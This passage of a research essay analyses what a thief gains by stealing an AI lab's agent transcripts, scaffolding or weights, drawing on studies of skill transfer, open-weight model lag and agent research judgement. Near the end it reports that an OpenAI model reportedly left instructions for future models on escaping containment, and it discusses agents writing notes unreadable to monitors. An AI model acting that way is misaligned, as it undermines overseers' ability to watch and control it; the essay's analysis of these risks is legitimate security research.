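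Those first readers may have been harsh if they were still angry about the release, but a month later the Hindustan Times article still described the AI labs' mathematical papers as almost impenetrable to human minds. The style of the machine-checked proofs may be part of the difficulty. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) compares the Lean code from OpenAI's projects with mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, and with Lean code from human research projects. By its measure of redundancy, OpenAI's proofs scored 0.071, human research code 0.028 and mathlib 0.015. The excess came from claims that the proofs did not need. A computer can check a proof that contains such claims, but a reader who wants to reuse the method has to find out which steps matter.

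People can confirm a result before they understand it. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies most of particle physics, has a consistent mathematical footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists examined the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. In the terms used for stolen records, this was equivalent to a successful re-run, and the physicists could not yet extend the work.

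A weaker substitute agent may not make up for the loss of the original. In the Information Age article, the writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. It is unclear whether the model was right. If it was wrong, a thief who relied on a publicly available model to sort a lab's records could discard the most valuable ones because the model could not follow them.

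#### Extending the results

One outsider claims to have gone further within weeks of the release. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, had an AI system read 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous, and pick out lemmas and methods that other mathematicians could reuse. One lemma comes from a manuscript on circuits, which are networks of AND and OR gates arranged in layers. OpenAI's manuscript used it to show that a certain problem needs very large circuits if they have three layers. By combining the lemma with established techniques, Xie claims a bound for the same problem with any fixed number of layers D, where D is at least 3. For inputs of n bits, the number of gates must be at least

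2^(c × (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1)))

Here c is a constant that depends only on D, and the bound holds for large enough n. With three layers, the exponent grows slightly faster than the square root of n. Adding layers shrinks the exponent, which weakens the bound.

If the proof holds, it is a clear case of someone extending an AI system's work without the system, its prompts or its working notes. But Xie has deferred the proof to another paper, and the original manuscript has not been peer reviewed. The original result covered three layers, so asking about four or more was the obvious next step, and the case tests technical skill better than judgement about what to pursue. Xie notes in the survey that some manuscripts rediscover known ideas without citing them, which makes it harder for a reader to see where a result belongs and what might follow from it.

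OpenAI has claimed a similar effect for an earlier result. In May 2026 it published a disproof, found by another unreleased model, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the work had already inspired further developments. The company is an interested party, but three months would be long enough for specialists to absorb one short result. Hundreds of long manuscripts at once would take longer, and their number probably delayed work on each one.

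The Yang–Mills proof extends another researcher's records, building on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. For more than thirty years, the written work was available to everyone, but too few people were able and willing to continue it. OpenAI's model, which had no part in the original research, extended it to cover the first half of the problem. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the second half, which concerns whether the theory allows massless particles, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

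## What prompts and scaffolding add

When a lab moves a project to a newer model, the new agent keeps the old one's prompts, tools and memory files. A thief's substitute agent has them only if the thief copied them. Premise 3, that someone who takes only the records gets none of the know-how, depends on the thief not having copied them. That premise is mostly false where the scaffolding is text.

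### Scaffolding inside the records

The scaffolding passes its instructions to the model as text, so a complete transcript contains them. In the warm-up project, the system prompt might include a rule to repeat any comparison whose gain is close to the variation between runs. The tool definitions come next, and the one for launching a training run gives the tool's name, a one-sentence description and the settings it accepts. A transcript of the following session also includes the memory file, with its line about switching off caching, so a copy of that one transcript would contain all of this.

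Many agents also load skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, each for one kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. How much of a skill ends up in a transcript depends on how the scaffolding loads it. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, put the full text of every active skill into the system prompt, so each complete transcript would contain them all. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*, showed the agent a short description of each part of a skill and let it choose which parts to open. In their spreadsheet tests, the agent opened the part with reusable scripts in only 6 per cent of tasks, yet its score fell by 8 points when they removed that part. At that rate, a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly include that part, though a handful probably would not.

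Some scaffolding improves itself from experience, which makes it hard to separate from the records. Tang and colleagues' system keeps three folders in one workspace: raw transcripts, a "wiki" of notes on recurring failures, and the skills an agent writes from those notes. The wiki also lists every proposed change to a skill, with its wording, its test score and whether the system kept it. *MEMOHARNESS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a scaffold as a settings file with accompanying text, which includes operating rules and lessons from earlier runs. For each run, it saves the transcript, the score and a diagnosis together with the version of the scaffold the agent used. Anyone who copied either workspace would get the current scaffolding and a history of failed attempts to improve it.

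A lab could store each prompt once, in a more secure place, and save only a reference to it in the transcripts. But the agent's reasoning often repeats or paraphrases its instructions, so some of their content would remain in the transcripts. The transcripts would also be harder for the lab's staff and automated monitors to interpret.

### What stays on the lab's systems

Huang and colleagues divide scaffolding into six parts. The last column below assumes a transcript that includes every exchange with the model.

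| Part of the scaffolding | What it controls | What a transcript would show |
|---|---|---|
| Context assembly | Which text the model receives | The text, but not the rule that selected it |
| Tool interaction | When and how the agent uses tools | Definitions, calls and outputs, but not the programs behind them |
| Generation control | Randomness and length of the model's output | Nothing, unless the log also saves the settings |
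| Orchestration | The order of model calls, such as planning before acting | The order in that session |
| Memory management | What the agent keeps between calls | The summaries and notes that the model received |
| Output processing | Checks on the final answer | The answer before the checks, and any error message that went back to the model |

A transcript shows what the scaffolding did on one occasion. A reader with thousands of transcripts could work out many of the scaffolding's rules, such as how full the context gets before the scaffolding summarises it.

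When the warm-up agent launches a run, the transcript contains the request and a reply that the job has started. It doesn't contain the service on the lab's servers that finds free machines, restarts failed jobs and stops the agent after forty runs, or the one that divides work among thousands of agents. The files may show that the agent had permission to use the cluster, but the permission itself is a setting on the lab's systems.

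The basic loop of model calls and tool calls is easy to replace. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool but keeps its strongest models on its own servers, so outsiders have the scaffold without the model it was made for. Zhao and colleagues ran three models from other developers inside Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and all three worked as agents in both. The published code also leaves out OpenAI's internal tools and the services that run its experiments.

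### How much the scaffolding changes results

The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex in five scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The four existing scaffolds scored between 36.1 and 72.2 per cent, and the one the team built scored 80.6. The gaps may not come from the scaffolding alone, because some of the existing scaffolds belong to complete products, which the team ran in the closest configuration it could reproduce.

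Other comparisons are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues gave the three models the same tests in Claude Code and in Codex, with no added skills.

| Test | Scaffold | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Pro) | Claude Code | 60.2% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| | Codex | 62.3% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| Questions that need web search (SealQA) | Claude Code | 45.9% | 51.8% | 49.4% |
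| | Codex | 22.6% | 36.5% | 21.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | Claude Code | 20.8% | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| | Codex | 42.2% | 37.0% | 34.4% |

Changing the scaffold moved scores by at most about three points in software engineering, but by 15 to 28 points, in opposite directions, in web search and business workflows. Zhao and colleagues counted a task as failed if the agent ran out of time or turns, so speed may explain some of the gaps. Both scaffolds are mainly for programming, which may be why they hardly differ there. Re-running a lab's experiments is also mostly programming, so a substitute agent in a public scaffold would probably lose little performance on that task.

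Good scaffolding still helps the strongest models, especially on long tasks. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that keeps a list of unfinished goals and marks one as done only when a tool's output confirms it. In customer-service tasks, when the agent is about to make a change, the scaffold pauses the change and shows the agent the relevant instructions. On a set of retail tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3 to 76.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5 from 72.4 to 87.9. The gain reached 32.2 points on the longest tasks. A research project that runs for weeks is far longer than any of these tests.

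### Using one model's scaffolding with another

Even if a thief has the lab's scaffolding, it may not suit her agent, because the lab fitted it to a different model. Several studies have tested how much less effective scaffolding becomes with another model.

Huang and colleagues built their scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex, starting from a single model call with no tools or examples. In each round, the model attempted practice tasks, the system recorded which of the scaffold's six parts had probably caused each failure, and a controller proposed a new version. The final scaffold raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench by 8.4 points. Huang and colleagues then applied it to six other models without repeating the search. All six improved, by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1, 23.3 for GLM-5 and 10.0 on average, slightly more than GPT-5.3-Codex had gained.

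The result is encouraging for reusing another lab's scaffolding, but the test had only 18 tasks and the paper gives no confidence intervals. One task is worth 5.6 points, more than either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 gained. Without GLM-5, the average gain falls to 7.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues compared a model's own skills with borrowed ones more directly. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each developed skills from their own successes and failures on six benchmarks, and then each model was tested with the other's skills. GLM-5.2 gained 7.6 points on average with its own skills and 4.2 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek gained 9.5 with its own and 4.2 with GLM's. Borrowed skills helped in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, DeepSeek scored 3.3 points lower on web search than it did with no skills.

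In this study, skills kept about half their benefit when transferred. The effect was similar when only the scaffold changed and the model stayed the same. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 gained 3.3 points from skills it had developed in Codex, compared with 7.6 from skills it had developed in Claude Code. In Codex, it gained 3.4 points from skills developed in Claude Code, compared with 6.0 from skills developed in Codex.

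Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, found a wider spread. In their method, a strong model edits a short instruction document and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. They developed documents for GPT-5.4 and gave them to two smaller versions of the model.

| Task | Model | No skill | GPT-5.4's skill | Skill developed for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
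| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7% | 19.2% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 28.8% | 27.2% |

Every borrowed skill helped, but the skills kept anywhere from about a sixth of their benefit to more than all of it. The models belong to one family, which should make transfer easier than it would be for a thief using another developer's agent.

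### Skills that hurt a stronger model

Tang and colleagues tested skill transfer between models from different developers and of very different sizes. One source was Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model that anyone can download, whose skills they gave to three stronger models.

| Model that received the skills | Mathematics, without and with | Spreadsheets, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9% → 62.6% | 40.8% → 40.6% |
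| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9% → 73.1% | 48.3% → 37.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.0% → 67.5% | 50.5% → 18.1% |

The mathematics skill roughly doubled the scores of all three, and for two of them it worked better than the skill they had developed themselves. The spreadsheet skill cut Gemini's score by almost two-thirds.

Tang and colleagues traced the damage to the contents of the spreadsheet skill, which included an instruction to write Python commands on a single line and rules for converting text. These instructions kept the small model from making errors it was prone to, but they stopped Gemini from writing one complete script, which it could do well. The skill also split the checking into many small steps, and Gemini sometimes ran out of allowed actions before it finished the task.

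A skill can also be too demanding for the model that receives it. Qwen-3.5-4B wrote a skill for searching long documents that lowered its own score from 30.2 to 28.5 per cent, because it tended to lose track of the steps and go back to its usual way of reading. The same skill raised Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1 to 52.9 per cent. An agent can write a good procedure that it can't carry out, so a thief with a stronger agent might get more from a lab's instructions than the lab's own agent did.

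Tang and colleagues report 54 cases in which a model was tested on the same benchmark with its own skill and with a borrowed one. The borrowed skill did better in 23, worse in 28 and equally well in 3. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the only closed model tested and the one with the highest average score, did better with its own skill in 7 of 8 comparisons. Weaker models had more to gain from borrowing because their own skills were often poor. This may be why borrowed skills look better in this test than in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where each model learned from a fairly capable partner.

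### Procedures, workarounds and local facts

General procedures, such as inspecting a workbook's structure before editing it, transfer to other agents because they describe the task. Workarounds for one model's weaknesses are useless or harmful to a model that doesn't have those weaknesses.

In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues divided skills from spreadsheet or business-workflow tasks into four parts each, then gave GLM-5.2 one part at a time while it worked on other benchmarks.

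| Part of the skill | Average change (points) | Cases improved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, monitoring and checking | +3.6 | 9 |
| Advice for particular situations | 0.0 | 3 |
| Instructions for particular tools | −0.5 | 1 |
| Reusable scripts | −0.7 | 1 |

This test changed the task but kept the same model. Someone who stole a lab's scaffolding would probably use it for the work the lab designed it for, where specific advice and scripts help most. The scripts added 8 points on the spreadsheet tasks they came from.

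A skill developed for one purpose can lower scores when used for another, even with the same type of file. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, developed one skill for handling PDF files from project managers' tasks and another from data scientists' tasks. Each skill raised scores on its own kind of task, by 11.7 and 6.2 points respectively, but lowered scores on the other kind by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

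Scaffolding also contains facts about the agent's environment. Yang and colleagues found that a spreadsheet skill developed with GPT-5.5 in Codex raised the same model's score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8 per cent, slightly above the 80.4 it reached with a skill developed there. One rule GPT-5.5 learned was to write finished values into the cells, even when the task mentioned formulas, because the grading program read only values. That rule should help any model that takes the same test, but it would be bad advice for someone who wanted a working spreadsheet. The paper does not measure how much of the gain came from this rule.

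The warm-up project could easily have instructions of all these kinds. The rule about repeating close comparisons would suit any agent. A rule against editing more than one file at a time might exist only because an earlier model lost track of its changes, and it would slow down a better model. The line about caching is useful to another lab only if it has the same type of machine and similar software. The text may not show which instructions are which, so a thief whose agent follows all of them could get worse results than with no instructions, as Gemini did with the small model's spreadsheet skill.

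A lab's scaffolding may also keep workarounds for models it no longer uses, which could make old scaffolding less valuable to a thief. But instructions that have survived several changes of model are more likely to be general. Belikova and colleagues found that skills developed from the transcripts of several models together reached 73.1 per cent when tested across models, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for skills from any single model. An automated lab with years of transcripts has material from many models, though perhaps all from one family.

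### Rebuilding scaffolding from scratch

The published costs of developing scaffolding are low, which counts against Premise 4, that a thief cannot cheaply make up for what she lacks. Yang and colleagues used between 21 and 214 million tokens to develop each skill for GPT-5.5. In a cost comparison by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex processed about 8.4 million tokens for $10.28. At that rate, a skill would cost roughly $25 to $260, though GPT-5.5's prices may differ. The finished skill documents were at most about 2,000 tokens long.

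On average across six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 per cent without a skill, 73.7 with instructions written by a human expert and 82.3 with the developed skill. The expert's instructions, at most about a page long, therefore gave nearly two-thirds of the improvement. They were less reliable for weaker models, whose scores they sometimes lowered.

Records of failure make the rebuilding more effective. Tang and colleagues tested their system with and without its wiki of past mistakes and rejected changes. Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 40.4 per cent on four benchmarks with no skill, 48.7 with skills it developed without the wiki, and 63.7 with skills it developed using the wiki. A thief whose agent differs from the lab's could therefore gain more from the history of how the lab arrived at its instructions than from the instructions themselves, since the history may show which rules were workarounds.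 But Gemini had only its own history in this test, so the result is weak evidence about how well another model would use that history.

All these methods need plenty of tasks with quick, reliable scores. GPT-5.5 scored 47.5 per cent with a spreadsheet skill that Yang and colleagues developed from a single example, and 78.0 per cent with one developed from the full training set. Spreadsheet tasks take minutes to score, but a lab may need days of computing to learn whether an agent chose a good training experiment, and longer to learn whether it chose a good line of research. Scaffolding that improves those decisions would therefore take a lot of time and computing to develop again. If it consists of text, it is the scaffolding a thief is most likely to find in the transcripts.

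## What the agent's weights add, and what can replace them

Someone who steals the records of the warm-up project also gets much of the agent's scaffolding, because the transcripts contain its text. She does not get the weights, which turned that text into decisions. Premise 4 of the argument that the know-how stays with the agent is that a thief cannot cheaply make up for what she lacks. Whether that is true of the weights depends on what they hold, which may include:

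- general research skill, such as writing a launch script, tracing a crash or telling a real gain from noise;
- judgement about which experiment to run next and when to abandon an idea, which the warm-up agent used when it tried half the batch size instead of a fifth warm-up length;
- knowledge of the lab's own code, settings and past results, which the weights contain only if the lab trained the model on internal material.

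### General skill and the open-weight lag

Agents that anyone can rent already have much of the general skill. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents an open research question each, along with GPUs and web access. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments, with people stepping in only for logistics, such as fixing a bug in the scaffolding. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

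The developer of a rented model can monitor a thief, refuse her requests, close her account or weaken the model for this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid these problems because developers have no control over copies that other people run. The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, though, and several groups have estimated by how many months.

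Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the average time between the two dates. The main test accepts a rough tie, while a stricter version requires the open model's estimated score to be higher.

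*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models only on cybersecurity, using 70 short tasks and longer attacks on simulated company networks. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Two later estimates also concern cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

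The newest figure is from December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models released since 2024 on a single scale.

| Source and date | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many abilities | The best on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
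| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times, September 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many abilities | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 differ by two or three months, so the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. It also depends on the date, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. AISI's network attacks resemble a research project more than its short tasks do, because they require many steps in sequence, and the lag on them was longer. But AISI ran fewer of these tests and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked cyber skill or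 because it could not sustain a long plan.

The trend is also unclear. AISI's figure for the lag had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's had widened slightly from three months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, could grow to nine months. The article attributes this to tighter American rules on renting out AI chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. This forecast depends on both restrictions holding.

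Even a nine-month delay may not protect a lab's records for long, because a thief can wait. Suppose a lab's agents ran on Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and someone copied their transcripts. By Raschka's index, the thief could have downloaded an equally capable model in early November. How much the thief loses by waiting depends on how quickly the records lose value. A trick that every developer will discover within weeks would be worth little by November, but a record of failed large training runs may still save the thief money a year later.

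The substitute is also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Premise 4 is therefore weak for general skill, at least against a thief who only needs an agent as good as the best public model of a few months ago.

### The lab's unreleased model

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use, but a lab may do its research with a model that it has not released. Epoch AI warns that its figure may understate the true gap for two reasons. Companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests.

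Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how the delay arises. In its charts, Anthropic treats internal access to the model as a separate stage before release. In March 2026 the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It announced the model publicly in April but gave outside access only to selected organisations that defend software from attack.

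About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model was similarly good at building cyber exploits. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. If they are right, the lag was roughly five months from the announcement and longer from the day Anthropic's staff began using the announced model. A thief who stole records from that March would have had to wait that whole time for an open-weight equivalent, and possibly longer for one with equivalent abilities other than hacking.

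Some models are never released, and outsiders can't tell how far ahead of the best open-weight models they are. OpenAI's mathematics model was still available only inside the company when the company published the 722 manuscripts. For outsiders to know the gap, a lab would have to run its private model and the best open-weight models on the same tests and publish the results, which would also reveal its lead to competitors.

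Automation could also widen the gap. If agents speed up a lab's work on its next model but testing and release take as long as before, the lab will be further ahead by the time outsiders get the current one. Fist and colleagues raise this possibility, though they call the risks they draw from it speculative. Even a constant four-month lag would mean a larger difference in ability if models improved faster. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at eight index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

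### Judgement about the next experiment

The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had good engineering skill and poor judgement. Each worked on the central question of an unpublished paper that humans had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, without being able to see the paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables receives data that no longer resembles what it has learned to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

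The agents had begun well, with first hypotheses that the human authors said resembled their own early ideas. But the persona agent, which had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, chose one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within its first fourteen hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It had 110 hours left before its deadline and spent them on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

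Criticism didn't help much either. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex tool and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. The poor judgement was therefore not limited to one company's weights or one scaffold.

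Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The task also required a paper, so an agent that had learned nothing useful could not simply say so.

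Anthropic has more favourable evidence from its own research. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed several models the session up to each of these moments and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

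Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the percentages don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. The difference between the two models is more informative. They were about five months apart, which is close to the measured lag of open-weight models, and the older one won 13 fewer comparisons in every hundred. If that difference carries over, a thief using a model five months behind would lose some judgement but keep much of it. With only 129 moments, chance could account for several of the 13 points.

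Anthropic's test covers a single step, chosen after a researcher has set the goal and done part of the work. The agents that failed in what Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations had to decide over several days whether their whole approach was worth continuing. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. But a Claude model did the scoring, and an employee had decided what to ask for in those tasks too. Anthropic still sees large gaps in how Claude chooses goals.

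If a lab's own agents cannot yet judge a whole project, its staff must be supplying that judgement, and a thief who takes the records without the weights loses none of it. Some of it will be in the records, as typed corrections, research briefs and decisions to stop. The records could also help where these agents failed. A substitute agent with the human authors' notes would have known which early ideas survived a proper test, and might not have rejected a good one after a weak test. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no such notes, so this remains a guess, and agents that rely too heavily on old notes could lose the advantage.

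How much this matters depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas are years apart and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a thief whose agent has ordinary judgement could continue much of a lab's work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a known score. A lab could estimate the proportion from its own project files, but outsiders have little evidence to base an estimate on.

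### Knowledge of the lab's own code and methods

A substitute agent starts without knowledge of a lab's private software. Anthropic's comparison gives some idea of how much that matters, although the company designed it to measure judgement. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, before any of the sessions took place, so it could not have been trained on them. It still matched the researchers' choices about half the time, using only the text of each session. The transcript therefore seems to have supplied most of the context the model needed to choose one next step.

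The test differs somewhat from a theft. All the models in it were Anthropic's, and if the company had trained Opus 4.5 on earlier internal work, the model may already have known the codebase. The sessions also included a researcher's instructions, which narrowed the choice. A model from another developer, given the same 129 transcripts, would be a fairer substitute agent, and Anthropic could easily run that comparison.

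Where a lab does train on internal material, its agent may act on facts that its transcripts don't mention. A substitute agent would discover some of them quickly, such as the caching fault, which causes a crash. It might never learn that the lab had found a dataset faulty, because a faulty dataset doesn't produce an error message. Such knowledge is the hardest part of the weights to replace. A thief's best way to recover it may be to train a substitute on the stolen transcripts, which would make the distinction between the records and the agent less clear.

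### Weights without the records

Someone who steals only the producing agent's weights gets all of the agent's skill and judgement, but none of the results it obtained after its training ended. If training ended in January and the theft happened in August, seven months of research are missing. The stolen agent could repeat the 26 warm-up runs competently, but its weights would contain no record of the comparison or of the finding that the gain vanished at small batches.

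The thief would have to decide what to investigate without a research brief or a list of failures. In one project, Anthropic's agents worked on supervising a strong model with a weaker one. According to Anthropic, they worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents designed every experiment. Someone with the weights could repeat that work for a similar sum if she thought of the problem and built a way to score it. The records would give her both, as well as the agents' method. Anthropic reports that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it deploys, and the records might also warn her of this.

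Repeating the project would cost only $18,000, but repeating a failed training run that had occupied a large cluster for weeks would cost far more. A thief is therefore worst off with only the weights when the results took the most computing to produce, and with only the records when the next step takes the most skill.

The advantage of stolen weights over a free download also shrinks as open-weight models catch up. By Raschka's measure, stolen Fable 5.1 weights would have given their holder about a two-month lead over someone who waited for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The weights of an unreleased model would keep their lead longer. Other developers' models would not contain any knowledge of the lab that is in the stolen weights, although other researchers might make the same discoveries.

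### An agent retrained on its own work

The argument that the records are unusable without the agent would be stronger if a lab retrained its agent every night on that day's transcripts. The agent would start each morning knowing what every session had learned the day before, so it wouldn't need memory files or summaries. If the lab then deleted the transcripts, a thief who copied its files would find code and scores with very little explanation. Premise 2, which places the know-how in the agent and the lab's systems, would be almost entirely true. Anyone who stole the weights would also get recent results that an ordinary agent's weights lack.

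But the lab would have good reasons not to delete the transcripts. They are the training data, and a model with a different architecture would need them again. If the agent learned something false, the lab would need the transcripts it learned from to find the error and undo it. Without the transcripts, the lab's staff would also have no way to check why the agent believed a result.

Some evidence suggests that frequent retraining is becoming easier. Epoch AI's data lists new versions of Claude Opus released on 24 November 2025, 5 February 2026 and 16 April 2026, about ten weeks apart. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. This is weak support for the imagined lab, because ten weeks is much longer than overnight and frequent releases don't imply training on internal research.

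The evidence favors keeping transcripts. To compare its models, Anthropic went back to sessions that were weeks or months old and reconstructed exactly what the agent had seen before each detour. It also tracks the success of its staff's sessions with Claude from one model to the next. Both tasks require saved transcripts, as does its monitoring of agents.

### Notes that only one agent can read

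A lab might instead keep complete notes that make sense only to the agent that wrote them. This could happen if agents stored their memory as lists of numbers from inside the model, which a model with different weights couldn't interpret. It could also happen gradually, if shorthand grew so dense that only a reader with the writer's habits could follow it.

The word "clean" in the image-classifier project's table and the label that misled the investigators at OpenAI are small signs of the shorthand. The papers in the shadow evaluations are a larger one. Kirgis and colleagues found the first submitted versions so hard to read that they asked the agents to rewrite them. A human reviewer still found one rewritten paper "dense and heavily hedged", and an AI reviewer had complained that a draft read like an internal document converted into a paper.

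But other models could read this writing. The AI reviewers understood the drafts well enough to identify many of the human experts' objections. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts written by a different model, though it made mistakes. The code was in better shape than the prose. The agents in the shadow evaluations left sprawling folders but also a single script that reproduced all their results. A thief with such files could re-run the work without understanding the explanation.

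Labs have a reason to accept terser notes, since every word an agent writes or reads takes computing. But the image-classifier agent made worse decisions when it stopped writing full log entries. That is only one project, but it suggests that an agent working across many sessions also needs notes it can understand without the context in which it wrote them.

Companies hide their models' reasoning from customers, which Tom's Hardware describes as another hurdle for developers who want to distil it. This is weak evidence about private notes, because the lab's own transcripts can still contain the full reasoning.

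Changing models also discourages private notes, because the successor has to read what its predecessor left. Fist and colleagues mention a report that an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test, left instructions for future models on escaping the company's containment measures. The location and contents of those notes are still unclear. If the report is accurate, the agent was writing for models with different weights, and a substitute agent would also have different weights. Notes that no other model could read would also be unreadable to the lab's monitors and staff, who need to know what their agents are doing.

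## What infrastructure adds, and what each theft is worth

Suppose a thief has the records of the warm-up project and an agent good enough to read them. To benefit from the shorter warm-up, she still needs training machines, training text, a reliable way to score the outcome, and software that does what the lab's internal training program did. The records contain only fragments of this infrastructure.

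### What a recipe needs to run

Compute is the one part of a lab's infrastructure that a thief can't copy, so she has to own or rent it. The 26 warm-up runs used a small test model, so a few rented machines might be enough to repeat them. But a shorter warm-up is useful only to someone who trains large models, which takes a cluster.

She could copy the training data, though it takes up far more space than the logs. Without it, she has to retune the recipe, because the best warm-up length may depend on the text as well as the model. A setting that suits the lab's mixture of web pages and code could be slightly wrong for hers.

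Evaluation suites matter most for small gains, such as the warm-up project's 0.6 per cent. Public benchmarks only partly replace the lab's private tests, because developers often tune their models for the public ones.

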